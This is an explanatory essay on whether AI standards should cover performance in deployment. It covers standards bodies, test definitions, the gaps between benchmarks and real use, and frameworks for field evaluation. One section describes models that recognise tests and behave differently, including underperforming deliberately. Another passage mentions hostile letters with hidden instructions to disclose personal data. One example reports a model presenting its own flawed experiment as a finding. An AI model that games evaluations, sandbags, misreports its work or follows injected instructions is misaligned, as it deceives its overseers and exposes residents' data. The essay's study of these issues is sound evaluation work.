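# Whether AI standards should cover performance in deployment, and how that performance could be evaluated

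## What AI standards cover and what the dispute is about

A technical standard is a published set of agreed rules or guidelines that lets many organisations do the same thing in the same way. Standards specify, for example, the thread of a screw or how a laboratory measures lead in drinking water. Over the past decade, the organisations that issue standards have begun publishing documents on artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these explain terms or describe how an organisation should manage its AI work, and a few describe tests under controlled conditions. Standards organisations have paid much less attention to how a system performs after release, with real users in a particular workplace, and there is disagreement about whether standards should cover this too.

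A guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two of the largest international standards bodies, formally defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) quotes this definition. The plan was published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that does measurement research. Under this definition, a company's in-house test protocol is not a standard, and neither is a popular benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), however many developers use it.

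### Who writes standards

ISO's members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). They work in more than 250 technical committees, and each member chooses which to join and how actively to take part. The main committee for AI is SC 42, a joint ISO and IEC subcommittee that ISO dates to 2017 and for which ANSI provides the secretariat. National committees follow its work. The British one, BSI's ART/1, also follows SC 42's European counterpart and lists 110 items in progress. Other bodies, including the engineers' association IEEE and the European organisations CEN and CENELEC, also write AI standards.

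A committee redrafts the text until its members reach consensus. ISO then circulates a draft international standard to all its members for three months of comment and voting, and approval requires a two-thirds majority. The process takes roughly three years from first proposal to publication, according to *Role of Standards* (2024) by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president on communications policy.

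Anyone with expertise can in principle help develop standards through a national body, but NTIA found that industry dominates. Reading the standards also costs money. NTIA added up the prices of those cited to it and got a total of more than $1,700. Governments care about who drafts the standards. China's market regulator says it has led work on 78 international AI standards, 49 of them for particular sectors, according to People's Daily's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). In the same month, the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, pressed the European Commission to be more open about how Europe's AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

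NIST does research and writes proposals, but it is not a standards body. Under a pilot project that began in 2025, it gathers comments on a topic, writes a "zero draft", and gives the draft to a standards body. For AI testing, the draft goes through INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If SC 42 takes up the draft, NIST will have no more say over the final text than any other contributor.

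### How a standard gains force

A standard creates no obligations by itself, but it gains force when someone with authority or bargaining power refers to it. *AI governance and standards* (2025), by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), describes three ways this happens. A legislator or regulator can cite the standard as a way of meeting a legal duty. In the European Union, for example, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. A public authority can ask for the standard when it buys goods or services. A private customer can write it into a contract, which may be how most small suppliers first encounter one.

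The effect of citing a standard depends on the standard's wording. Standards bodies use "shall" for requirements and "should" or "may" for guidelines, so a contract that cites a standard made up of "should" statements binds the supplier to very little. NTIA also warns that many standards explain how to measure a risk without setting the level at which it becomes unacceptable. A company can fully comply with such a standard and still run a system that most people would think too dangerous. According to NTIA, only law or regulation can set that level and enforce it.

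Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, system or organisation meets a standard's requirements. A supplier can assess itself, a customer can check before buying, or an independent body can check and issue a certificate. Assessors also have standards to meet, such as ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies that certify products, and ISO/IEC 42006 for bodies that audit AI management systems. A certificate is only as useful as the requirements behind it, so it matters what kind of requirements an AI standard contains.

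### Four kinds of standard

A **vocabulary** standard defines terms. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, does this for AI. A contract or test report that uses its terms is harder to misread, but conforming to the standard doesn't make a system safer.

A **management process** standard concerns the organisation rather than the product. The main AI example is ISO/IEC 42001 (2023). In ICC's summary, organisations that adopt it must show that they can evaluate and reduce risks, keep good records about their data and communicate clearly with partners and customers. Independent auditors can verify this and certify that the organisation has a working procedure, but their certificate gives no error rate for any system the organisation sells.

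A **test method** standard describes how to take a measurement. For example, ISO/IEC TS 4213 describes how to measure the performance of classifiers, which are systems that sort items into categories. Two laboratories that apply the same method to the same classifier and data should get comparable figures. The method does not determine whether a given result, such as 92% accuracy, is good enough.

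A **performance threshold** specifies what level of performance is acceptable. In an example NTIA takes from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, a standard for auditing bias may have to say how much a system's performance can vary by race or gender before the system counts as biased. Setting that limit is as much a judgement about values as about measurement, and NTIA notes that standards bodies hesitate to make such judgements alone.

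All four kinds of standard can be "horizontal", applying across industries, or "vertical", serving one sector such as health care or transport. SC 42 works mostly on horizontal standards, and mostly on concepts and governance. In June 2024, NIST counted SC 42's projects and found that only 3 of the 28 published, and 4 of the 33 in progress, were about measurement. None dealt with monitoring the societal outcomes of deployed systems. The count is now old (iTeh's catalogue *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* lists 45 published standards), and "societal outcomes" is narrower than performance in use. The count is still the clearest numerical evidence for the critics' complaint that AI standards have concentrated on process.

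### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

People who work on AI standards call the checking of systems TEVV, for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The four words are nearly interchangeable in ordinary speech, but NIST's outline for a future standard, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), defines them separately, borrowing from older ISO definitions.

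| Term | Meaning in NIST's outline | NIST's example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The umbrella term: finding out, by a documented method, whether or how far something meets a set of criteria | An organisation compares software vendors to find the best for its needs |
| Verification | Evaluation against the specification to which the developer built the system | A software provider confirms that a system meets the client's written specification |
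| Validation | Evaluation against the requirements of a specific application or intended use | A buyer checks that a system meets its business needs |
| Testing | One method of evaluation: measuring defined characteristics by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure | An assessor counts how many inputs from a fixed dataset get the expected answer |

Verification and validation are goals, and testing, user interviews and surveys are some of the ways to reach them. Testing in this sense requires the tester to define in advance what to measure and how, precisely enough for someone else to repeat the procedure. Many worthwhile questions about an AI system can't be tested this way, because nobody can specify all the relevant factors or hold them constant.

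Unlike verification, validation "requires insight into the user of a system", according to NIST. The evaluator has to know the use, the setting and the needs of the organisation concerned. A developer can verify a model against a specification without knowing who will eventually use it, but cannot validate it for a hospital ward or tax office it knows nothing about. NIST points out that developers understand the model but seldom see what resellers and end users do with it, while end users know their own requirements but lack the technical insight. Much of the dispute over deployment comes from this division of knowledge along the supply chain, since a standard addressed to either party alone requires something that party cannot fully supply.

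These definitions are not final. NIST's project page, updated in July 2026, still listed the TEVV draft as an outline, and said the draft will not focus on specific methods. In August, NIST published a separate draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), with a four-stage method for organisations to build assessments around their own objectives. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasted this method with one-size-fits-all tests. Not everyone accepts the TEVV scheme. Hugging Face (2025), which hosts more than two million public AI models, told NIST that AI evaluation is wider than TEVV and includes exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact. (Newer NIST documents may use "SI" instead of "AI", as in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), because a presidential order of September 2026 told US agencies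 to write "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.)

### From the laboratory to the field

The methods themselves differ in how much the evaluator controls. Suppose that a city council buys an assistant that drafts replies to residents' letters.

A benchmark gives the evaluator the most control. The council or the developer assembles 1,000 stored letters, with a reference answer for each and a scoring rule. Anyone can run the same letters through next year's version and compare the scores. But the test doesn't include the clerks, so the score would be the same whether a clerk rewrote half of every draft or sent a wrong one unread.

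In a scripted attack, the evaluator writes hostile inputs in advance, such as letters with hidden instructions to disclose a neighbour's details, and counts how many succeed. This covers misuse that ordinary benchmarks leave out, but it doesn't cover ordinary use or attackers who change tactics after the first failure. Benchmarks and scripted attacks are both laboratory tests, because the evaluator sets the conditions.

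In a field test, people use the system for realistic tasks. Twenty clerks might work with the assistant for two weeks while twenty others work without it. The council still chooses the clerks, the period and the comparison, but it can now see how the clerks use the drafts. However, the clerks know they are being watched, and two weeks is too short to reveal rare errors or the carelessness that may set in by the sixth month.

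Post-deployment monitoring means measuring the system repeatedly or continuously once it is in service. The council controls little beyond what it records, but it can observe every real letter and every clerk for as long as it chooses. It has no comparison group, so it doesn't know how the same letters would have been handled without the assistant. Often it also can't tell whether a reply was correct, because a resident who acts on bad advice may never write back. The evidence arrives only after residents have been exposed to the risk.

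Evaluation in deployment consists of field tests in actual settings and post-deployment monitoring. These do not fit NIST's definition of testing well. The council can repeat its monitoring procedure every month, but never on the same letters, so a change in the figures may come from the assistant, the clerks or the season. Much of this work counts as evaluation and can support validation, even though it is not testing.

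### The question and the main answers

The question is whether standards bodies should issue standards for evaluating AI in deployment, and how an organisation could do such an evaluation in a way that an outsider can check. The answer may depend on the kind of standard. A shared vocabulary for field evidence would burden almost nobody. A management standard might require the deployer to monitor its systems but leave the method open. A test method would also prescribe how to sample conversations or run a field test, and a threshold would set the highest error rate allowed for the council's assistant in service. Someone could reasonably favour the first two and oppose the others.

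Some would extend AI standards to deployment, arguing that buyers and the public need to know how systems work in use. Others would improve laboratory tests first. Jake Taylor, who runs the company Axiomatic AI, leans this way in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026), which calls for public, standardised testing tools and safety benchmarks. NIST is already doing some of this work with a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A third group would leave deployment to sector regulators and deployers, who know the setting. The ICC takes a related position on behalf of business. It wants standards to contain the agreed requirements, and less formal, community-led projects to provide practical guidance for particular uses.

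## Which claims a laboratory test can support

Laboratory tests are cheap to repeat and don't put the public at risk, which are good reasons to use them in a standard wherever they are enough. But people often use one score to support several claims, including claims about things the test did not measure.

The supplier of the council's letter-drafting assistant reports that the model drafted an acceptable reply to 80% of the letters in a benchmark. The council wants to know whether residents will get correct replies sooner. To conclude from the score that they will, the council has to make four inferences.

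| Inference | What has to be true | Where the score stops being evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From test items to similar tasks | The stored letters resemble those the council will receive | The supplier hand-picked the letters, or the mix of letters has since changed |
| From the model to the whole system | The council's instructions, document search and filters do not spoil the model's answers | The supplier tested the bare model, or another version |
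| From the system to the system with users | Clerks give the assistant what it needs and can tell a good draft from a bad one | No clerk took part in the test |
| From use to outcome | Better drafts lead to correct replies that arrive sooner | The test ended with the draft |

### Writing down the claim

The evaluator first writes the claim as one sentence that names the system and version, the users, the task, the comparison and the result. For the council, it might read: "Housing clerks who use version 3 of the assistant answer letters faster than clerks who do not, and make no more errors." The evaluator then goes down the table and notes the evidence for each inference, stopping at the first inference without evidence and narrowing the claim. If the supplier has only its benchmark, the claim becomes "the model drafts acceptable replies to about 80% of letters like these". This narrower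 claim is still worth certifying because a buyer could use it to rule out weak suppliers.

NIST makes similar recommendations in NIST AI 800-2, its draft guidance on benchmarks, which it announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, NIST recommends that evaluators state what they want to measure, how they will use the result, and whether the benchmark measures that quality directly or is a proxy for it. In the draft, NIST considers automated benchmarks best suited to tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less effective for subjective or changing tasks and for evaluations with a human in the loop.

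Most of these limits apply to the council's assistant. Readers will disagree about whether a reply is courteous, housing rules change, and each draft goes to a clerk before a reply reaches the resident. The draft guidance does not cover the methods that would address these limits, although NIST expects to write voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation.

### From test items to similar tasks

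Even the modest claim about "letters like these" requires an inference. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that a single score can represent. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, while *generalised accuracy* is performance on all potential questions similar to them.

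In an invented example, the council has 100 test letters. The assistant always drafts an acceptable reply to 50 of them. On each of the other 50, it succeeds 60% of the time, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Its average success rate is 80% under either definition, but the uncertainty differs. The table gives the 95% margin of error in percentage points.

| Runs per letter | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalised accuracy |
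|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±6.8 | ±7.8 |
| 10 | ±2.1 | ±4.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±3.9 |

Repeated runs remove the uncertainty that comes from the model's inconsistency. With enough of them, the council would know exactly how well the assistant handles these 100 letters. It would still not know whether 100 other letters would have been easier or harder, so no number of reruns can bring the margin of error below 3.9 points. Halving that minimum would take four times as many letters.

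The difference between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy matters most when a supplier says that its model beats a competitor's. NIST researchers analysed results from 22 leading language models on three popular benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In such a pair, one model did better on the benchmark's questions, but the results don't show that it would do better on similar ones. The researchers also demonstrate a regression method, the generalised linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each model's capability. It gives narrower margins of error but requires more assumptions about the data.

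No statistical method can establish that the test letters resemble the real ones. The margins above assume that the council drew its 100 letters at random from the letters it cares about. If it collected them in spring and the rules on rent support change in July, the margin does not apply to the July letters, which come from a different population. A hospital can face the same problem when it buys a sepsis prediction model built partly on another hospital's records.

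An average score also doesn't show the pattern of failures. NIST's summary compares two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models scored roughly 83%. On word problems about tables of penguins, the models' results on each question were fairly consistent, and the questions varied more in difficulty. On problems about whether an argument is logically valid, results on each question were less consistent. A deployer can do more about failures of the first kind, by finding the kinds of question that go wrong and sending them to a person.

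### From the model to the whole system

The council's assistant will combine a model with instructions, a search through council documents, filters and a screen on which clerks read the drafts. A fault in any of these additions can make the assistant perform badly even if the model is good.

When the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, tested whether language models steer home buyers by race, it also found problems that automated scoring had missed. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations signed, NFHA says it scored the models' recommendations automatically and then had people check the raw data. They found invented content and faults in the prompt templates, the standard text into which the software inserts each request. NFHA gives no counts, so we can't tell from the letter how common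 these problems are.

The evidence on small changes of wording is better. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes tests of AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them act. The tests covered 14 models from three companies in more than 500 benchmark runs, with each task repeated five times. Agents often coped with technical faults, such as a service that timed out, but failed when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. They also frequently got different results when they repeated a task under identical conditions. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time on a task would complete it five times in a row only about one time in six.

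The researchers also compared models released between early 2024 and late 2025. Accuracy rose steadily, while reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and the ability to predict failure, improved only marginally. They call the findings preliminary, and they used a small number of benchmarks. Still, a standard based only on average accuracy would not show how little reliability had improved.

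The council can do all of this before deployment by testing the assistant exactly as it will be installed, rewording the letters and running each one several times. Princeton University's researchers also think that automated tests can measure reliability, and they want NIST to add it to its benchmark guidance. If a supplier has tested only the bare model, the first remedy is a better laboratory test.

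### From the system to the system with users

The next inference is harder to defend in this way. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared language models working alone with the same models used by ordinary people.

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a good answer might mention. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses.

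| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition at least 90% of the time. The transcripts show that they mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases when talking with participants, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Even when the model had mentioned a relevant condition, many participants left it out of their final answer. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about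 a third of them correct, and participants were poor at picking out the right ones.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while its users scored below 20% on the scenario itself. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model told to act as a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their scores for each scenario weakly predicted which courses of action real people would get right, but did not predict which conditions real people would name.

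The drop in identifying conditions, from 94.9% for the models alone to less than 34.5% for participants, probably overstates the loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that listed more possibilities would pass more easily, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap in choosing a course of action was much smaller, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant. The models alone chose correctly only 56.3% of the time, so a buyer who relied on that laboratory result instead of the exam scores would have had more realistic expectations.

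This study was an online experiment with invented cases and no participants who were ill, yet adding people was enough to expose the problem. It is therefore strong evidence for testing with users, but weaker evidence that such tests must wait until a system is deployed.

### From use to outcome

People can use a system competently and still get no benefit from it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has studied this with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. METR (2026) describes the original experiment, which used data from February to June 2025, and a follow-up.

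Developers listed the tasks they planned to do, METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI tools for, and the developers recorded how long each task took. In the first study, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR also found that developers' own estimates of their speed-up can be quite unreliable, so satisfaction surveys may be poor evidence of benefit for a standard to rely on.

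The follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first study, METR estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new participants, it estimates a 4% cut, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

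METR regards these figures as very weak evidence and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to join. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. The lower pay of $50 an hour, down from $150, may also have put people off. A field experiment can go wrong in ways a benchmark cannot, because its participants have preferences about which group they are in.

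Even a precise measure of how long tasks take would not show whether the tools were worth having, because a developer who finishes a task in 18% less time may also write worse code, or code that nobody needed. Some developers told METR that they attempted different kinds of task when they had AI, and others said that the quality of the finished work differed.

Unlike Bean and colleagues, METR did not compare its participants' results with a benchmark of the same tasks. The results contrast only with the general reputation of coding tools, so they don't prove that benchmarks mislead, although they are often cited as proof. METR's studies do show that a field result can go out of date as fast as a laboratory one. Anyone who had written "AI slows experienced developers" into a procurement rule in mid-2025 would have had to reconsider it within a year.

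### Whether a higher score means better work

Buyers often use benchmarks only to choose between two models. For this purpose, scores do not have to equal performance in deployment, as long as the model that scores higher also performs better there.

The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmarks, and it also gives models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing a chart or planning an experiment. Graders check the output by hand against the standards they would apply to an employee. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with six models and 11 tasks. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both met 65% of the graders' criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The index was a good guide for these two models, as it had also put them close together, with 166 points for Astra and 164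 for Fable (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

However, a high rank on the index did not mean that a model's work was good enough. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer versions of these two. None of the six, including the two that topped the index, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

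A general index can also be the wrong benchmark for a particular job. It averages over mathematics, programming and other skills, so two models with different strengths can get the same total. Lee's figures for the earlier pair show this on a small scale, with Astra ahead in mathematics and Fable ahead in software engineering. The October round had only 11 tasks, and with so few, a different choice of tasks could move an average by several points. Epoch's grading is itself a laboratory test, though an unusually realistic one. It compares a model's output with what an employee would have to deliver, which a ranking of models does not do.

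Epoch also reports one case in which a laboratory result did carry over to use. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch dropped the task from its tests and now partly automates it in its daily work. The conditions favoured this result, because the task was narrow, the tester was also the user, and a bad chart is easy to spot. Hong and colleagues found that the models generally did better on clearly defined tasks such as data analysis than on open-ended tasks that call for judgement. In one open-ended task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with settings that left 22% of the runs without an answer, then reported this as a finding about the models under study.

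Such successes may be more common than the published record suggests, because researchers have less reason to publish when a benchmark correctly predicts an unremarkable outcome than when its prediction is far off.

### Other explanations for the gaps

Anyone who wants to use these studies to justify a requirement should expect three objections.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, using models that are now far behind the best, so their percentages don't show how well a chatbot released in late 2026 would perform. They accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether real users would benefit. The two sources of loss they identified are more likely to last. A better model could reduce the first by asking about missing symptoms, but people would still have to choose what to believe. Epoch's November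 results came from some of the strongest models available, so the age of the models cannot explain them.

The users in the medical study had no training, while the control group had the advantage of familiar tools. Whether this weakens the conclusion depends on the claim. Untrained people are the right test population for a public chatbot, because a clinic cannot train everyone who opens its website. But a trial with untrained clerks might underrate an assistant for council staff, since the council can train them. By the second METR study, the returning developers had both months of extra experience and better tools, and the two effects cannot be separated in the data.

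**The tasks were artificial.** Participants in the medical study earned £2.25 for pretending to have symptoms. Real patients would be more worried and perhaps more careful, and they would know their own bodies. These differences could explain why every group did badly, but they are a weaker explanation for why people with a model did no better than people without one, because both faced the same invented cases. The developers in METR's first study worked on real tasks of their own choosing, and the study still found a slowdown.

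The objections reduce the size of the gaps and make it hard to apply any of the figures to a new product. The main inference is still doubtful, though, because none of the objections is a reason to expect a model's score alone to predict what its users achieve.

### When a model recognises a test

A system may also behave differently under test. Test inputs often have recognisable features, such as invented names, unusually tidy formatting or a scenario that resembles published benchmarks. If a model's behaviour depends on those features, its test results are poor evidence for a claim about how it behaves without them.

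Suppose that the council's assistant follows the hidden instructions in 5% of hostile letters that have no signs of being a test, and in 0.1% of those that do. If 90% of the test letters have such signs, the council will measure a failure rate of about 0.6%, while residents face a rate of 5%. Testing a hundred times as many letters would make the measurement more precise, but it would still be about 0.6%.

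A model can behave differently in tests and in deployment without intending to deceive. Training on many test-like examples of hostile requests could make it cautious about similar requests but leave it careless about other hostile ones. The problem is worst for claims about safe or honest behaviour, which a model may show in one setting and not in another. A high score on a difficult calculation is more reliable evidence, since recognising the test does not supply the answer. A low score is less reliable, because the model might be performing below its ability.

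An evaluator can look for the effect by running the same test twice, once with the telltale features and once with inputs that match real ones as closely as possible. A difference between the results is a warning, but finding none is only mildly reassuring, because the evaluator may have overlooked the features that matter.

Scores can also be inflated if test questions have leaked into the training data, or if a model with internet access looks up the answers during the test, which NIST's draft guidance treats as a form of cheating. Developers may also inflate scores by tuning a model to a popular benchmark. Transformer's *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world* calls this an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target.

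### The case for better laboratory tests

Critics and defenders of laboratory tests agree on many of these faults but draw different conclusions. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual static benchmarks cannot give assurance about different domains or groups of users, and that many become much less useful within months. Companies and governments nevertheless use them for decisions about release and procurement. The group cites a review which found that fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations, by December 2023, took account of how people interact with the system.

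The remedy Weidinger and colleagues propose includes better laboratory tests, shaped by data from use. If monitoring shows that AI-written code works but that programmers often misunderstand it, the next benchmark should test whether code is easy to read as well as whether it runs. Without field evidence, nobody would know to add that measure. They also say that red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and case-by-case audits still fall far short of systematic assessment.

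The rival view is that standards bodies should first fix their existing tests. The most developed public attempt to do so is NIST's platform for grading models, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Outside organisations can submit a task and a dataset, which NIST keeps hidden from developers (NIST, 2026). Developers submit models, and NIST publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme launched in July 2026 with results from one model and three tests, on quantum dots, genomic data and events in video. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks.

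Sequestered data is a good safeguard against leaked questions and makes it harder to tune a model to the test. It does not prevent a model from recognising that it is being tested, since unfamiliar questions can look like test questions. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, but suggest that some generalisation might become possible once the programme has many more datasets.

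AITE's most promising feature for deployers is the chance to supply their own data. If NIST accepted the council's task, the council could submit several hundred real letters with its own scoring rule and learn how leading models perform on the kind of letter it receives. The results would then be much stronger evidence of how the models perform on similar tasks. The test would not cover the council's own software, which the council could test separately.

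A bad result from such a test would often be enough to reject a model. If a model cannot draft acceptable replies when it has all the information, it is unlikely to help clerks much unless they can spot and correct its errors quickly. A good result is weaker evidence that the model will help, because that conclusion also depends on all the later inferences. Laboratory tests are therefore better suited to setting minimum requirements than to supporting claims of benefit. A standard could require a passing score before anyone uses the system, but bar suppliers from citing that score as proof that clerks work faster or that residents get better answers. NIST's ARIA pilot, which brings people into the evaluation, is one attempt to gather the evidence needed for those claims.

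## Defining the deployment context and what to measure

Before collecting evidence from a system's use, an evaluator has to describe that use precisely enough for a second evaluator to test the same thing. "We tested the chatbot with patients" is too vague, because it could describe an afternoon with ten healthy volunteers or a year in a busy clinic.

Suppose a network of clinics has a patient-advice chatbot that handles 50,000 conversations a month. (The network and all its figures are invented.) Patients open the chatbot on the clinics' website and describe a problem, and it recommends one of four things: self-care at home, a routine appointment, a conversation with the duty nurse today, or an ambulance. If it recommends talking to the nurse, it shows a button that opens a chat with them.

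Drafters can borrow the idea of a context description from existing work. NIST's report on the ARIA pilot uses the term "context of use" and cites ISO 9241-11, a 2018 usability standard. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework also recommends that organisations document a system's tasks, the limits of its knowledge, and how people will use and oversee its output. A description for the clinics might look like this.

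| Element | What to record | Clinic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Who uses the system, and what they can and can't be expected to know | Adult patients, and people writing for a child or relative; a tenth of conversations are in Spanish |
| Tasks | What users are trying to do | Decide whether to seek care, and how soon |
| System boundary | The components and versions under test, and the first and last events that count | Model, instructions, website, nurse button and nurses' queue; from the first message until the patient reaches a clinician or 24 hours pass |
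| Workflow | What happens before and after, and who can correct an error | Nurses answer from 8 am to 8 pm; nobody checks the advice before the patient reads it |
| Stakes | The worst plausible error, and how quickly it does harm | A patient having a heart attack stays at home; harm within hours |
| People affected | Those who feel the effects without using the system | Patients who phone instead, nurses, the local emergency department |

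The clinics can check the description cheaply by giving it to two evaluators with 50 old conversations and asking each to note which conversations the test should cover and what a good result would be. For example, if a woman writes at 11 pm about her father's chest pain, the table shows that she counts as a user, but it doesn't cover what the chatbot should do about less urgent cases when no nurse is on duty. If the evaluators disagree about such cases, the clinics should fix the description before they pay for a test.

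### From a worry to a number

The description of the deployment context determines where to look, but the evaluator must still choose what to measure. The qualities people care about are often constructs, which can't be observed directly. Over-reliance is one example. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) proposes a six-stage procedure for turning a concern into a measurement and then using the measurement to reach a decision. The output of each stage feeds the next.

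| Stage | What evaluators do | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Ask people outside the development team what they expect and fear, and turn the answers into named constructs | Context brief |
| Identify | Choose methods, scenarios, participants and data | Evaluation design plan |
| Represent | Run trials with people, alongside automated tests if useful | Evaluation execution plan |
| Compare | Score what happened and connect it to the constructs | Findings synthesis report |
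| Learn | Discuss the findings with those who must act on them | Stakeholder insights brief |
| Extend | Track changes in the system and its use, and revise the earlier work | Continuous monitoring plan |

The running example is a school where staff and families worry about a classroom chatbot. In the first stage, evaluators turn this worry into a construct, over-reliance, meaning that teachers and students "might defer their own decisions and judgments to an educational chatbot". They then look for behaviour that would reveal it. One indicator is how often a teacher checks AI-generated quizzes against the required learning outcomes, which evaluators can trace through chatbot transcripts, quiz results and records of what the teacher did next.

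Briggs, Westling and Skeadas work out the same case in more detail in *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*. They treat reliance as a spectrum, since handing over a rote task may be sensible. In one of their exercises, a student takes a grammar and vocabulary quiz that the AI tool delivers and marks. Evaluators check whether the student challenges the tool when it marks a correct answer wrong. They write each such check as a statement, score it yes or no for each student, and combine the scores across classrooms.

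Turning these scores into a metric also requires choosing a denominator. If the tool wrongly rejects 200 correct answers and students let 120 of those rejections stand, the rate of mistaken deference is 60%. This denominator is reasonable because it includes only cases in which deferring would be a mistake, so a student who accepts good feedback doesn't look over-reliant.

Briggs and colleagues also propose a less convincing indicator, which is whether students ask the tool if their answers are correct. They point out that asking can either supplement a student's own judgement or replace it. A "yes" could therefore indicate care or dependence, and we couldn't tell which, even with data from a hundred classrooms.

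The timing of these choices matters too. Schwartz and colleagues plan the measures in the second stage but list "finalized metrics" among the results of the fourth, after the trials. NIST likewise matched items to constructs only after testing in its first ARIA pilot. That is understandable in exploratory work, but in a conformity assessment it would let a supplier choose the most favorable metric after seeing the data. A standard could require evaluators to set the scoring rule before testing and log every later change. Schwartz and colleagues already recommend documenting departures from the plan.

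### Whether CIRCLE works

There is very little evidence on whether the six-stage CIRCLE framework improves validity. Schwartz and colleagues report no trial of it, and Briggs and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on the CIRCLE paper, call the classroom case hypothetical. The claims that CIRCLE improves validity are based on its design. For example, tests in realistic settings should predict everyday use better than tests in artificial ones, and comparison groups should help rule out other explanations. These arguments are plausible, but they support the individual methods, most of which are older than CIRCLE, more than the framework as a whole.

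A fair trial would have two teams evaluate the same deployment separately, then compare their constructs, metrics and verdicts. It would also check whether their results predicted later performance better than an ordinary benchmark did, and record the time and money spent. Schwartz and colleagues accept that their process is slower and more expensive than automated testing, and that many teams may be unable to sustain it alone.

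The framework is also supposed to reflect local concerns while producing results that organisations can compare across sites, and these aims can conflict. If one school defines over-reliance as unedited quizzes and another as unchallenged marking, their percentages aren't comparable. Schwartz and colleagues suggest shared libraries of constructs, but these are still future work. For now, a drafter could require the framework's context brief without claiming that the whole procedure has been shown to work.

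### NIST's TEVV-Athlon

NIST's draft AI 200-2, on which comments closed in October 2026, is a more general framework. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, describes its four stages. An organisation first "articulates and organizes" its objectives, then "defines and constructs" the evaluation, "applies and measures", and finally "synthesizes and interrogates" the results to inform a decision.

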